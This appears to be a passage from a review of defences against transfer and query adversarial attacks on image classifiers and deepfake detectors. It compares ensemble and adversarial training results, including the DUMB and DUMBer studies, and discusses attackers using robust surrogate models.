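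Zimmer and Karame also found a defence that depends on how the owner divides the data. With the default learning rate, when the owner trained seven networks, each on all of the CIFAR-10 training data, and averaged their outputs, accuracy under the transfer attack was 0%. When each network instead learned from a separate seventh of the data, accuracy was 63%, and almost the same under the query attack, but clean accuracy fell from 96% to 86%. The protection may come from each network having fewer images as well as from having different ones.

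Adversarial training was the best defence against both transfer and query attacks. A single CIFAR-10 network trained this way had 69% accuracy under transfer attacks, 68% under query attacks and 86% on clean images. The best tuned network without adversarial training had 51%, 30% and 87%. However, adversarial training took up to 40 hours of processor time per model. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most real applications may not need robust models immediately, because current defences are expensive and reduce accuracy, and other design choices could lower the risk.

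### Adversarial training when the attacker has other data

Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025), in *DUMB and DUMBer*, repeated the earlier DUMB tests on targets protected by nine training methods. Each method altered a fifth of the training images. Six used gradient-based attacks, and three used noise or other simple changes. The surrogates and targets were trained on images from Bing or Google, so the experiment does test data mismatch. Accuracy on clean images barely changed, except with one method that combined FGSM and PGD images.

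They measured the benefit as the relative fall in attack success. If an attack succeeds 50% of the time against the ordinary target and 20% against the protected one, the benefit is 60%. The benefit was negative in 20.53% of the tests, meaning the training made the attack more successful.

The paper describes these failures as most common when both the architecture and the data differ. But its percentages are shares of all failures, and those cases contain the most pairs of models. Dividing the failures in each case by the number of pairs gives the approximate failure rates below.

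| | Same image source | Different image source |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | 11% | 12% |
| Different architecture | 26% | 24% |

A different image source hardly changed how often the training backfired, while a different architecture roughly doubled the rate. But in one task, telling men from women, the training gave considerably less protection when the image sources differed.

Most failures were also harmless. A rise in attack success from 2% to 3% counts as a 50% relative loss, and 73% of the failures involved attacks that had fooled the ordinary target at most 20% of the time. Only 8% involved attacks that had succeeded more than 40% of the time, and their success rose by a relative average of less than 6%. The results therefore support adversarial training against an attacker with different training data, provided the attacks are strong enough to matter.

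Serrano and colleagues found a more serious problem in deepfake detectors. They added altered images to the training data in the same proportion and tested the detectors on familiar images from FaceForensics++ and unfamiliar ones from Celeb-DF-V2. The table gives the average success rate of attacks crafted on other detectors.

| Altered images used in training | FaceForensics++ | Celeb-DF-V2 |
|---|---|---|
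| None | 68.7% | 55.8% |
| PGD, crafted on the same architecture | 34.2% | 59.9% |
| PGD, crafted on several architectures | 14.4% | 54.1% |
| FPBA, crafted on several architectures | 25.9% | 48.9% |
| All three attacks, several architectures | 6.2% | 57.0% |

The most varied training almost eliminated successful attacks on familiar images but gave no protection on unfamiliar ones. The training slightly improved the detectors' AUC on clean Celeb-DF-V2 images, so worse clean performance doesn't explain the lack of protection. However, the success rates include images that the detectors would have misclassified without an attack.

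The surrogates and targets shared their training data, so these results concern only the images under attack. They still matter to an owner because adversarial training may be much less useful if the private training set differs from the images customers send, whatever data the attacker has.

### Robust models as surrogates

Both DUMB studies probably overstate the protection, because they crafted every gradient-based attack on ordinarily trained models. Even the "white-box" attacks on protected detectors used unprotected versions of those detectors. An attacker can instead download an adversarially trained surrogate. In *Defense That Attacks*, such surrogates worked far better than ordinary ones against adversarially trained targets.

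The size of that effect depends on the perturbation budget. The attacks used a budget of 16/255, eight times the 2/255 used in adversarial training. One of the study's adversarially trained networks, a DenseNet-121, had 63.5% accuracy on clean images but 8.1% under a white-box attack at 5/255, so targets like this have little robustness left at 16/255.

At 4/255, Wang, Zheng and colleagues found much less transfer among four adversarially trained classifiers, where attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time on average. The choice of surrogate still mattered. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 was fooled by about 7% of PGD images crafted on the other three classifiers, but by only 0.4% of those crafted on an ordinary ResNet-50.

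*Defense That Attacks* recommends measuring both how well a robust model resists attack and how well it works as a surrogate. This matters most to an owner considering publishing a robust version of a private classifier, because attackers would get a surrogate that had learned from the private images. Even an owner who publishes nothing should test the classifier against attacks made with other people's robust models, at the budget it was trained to resist.
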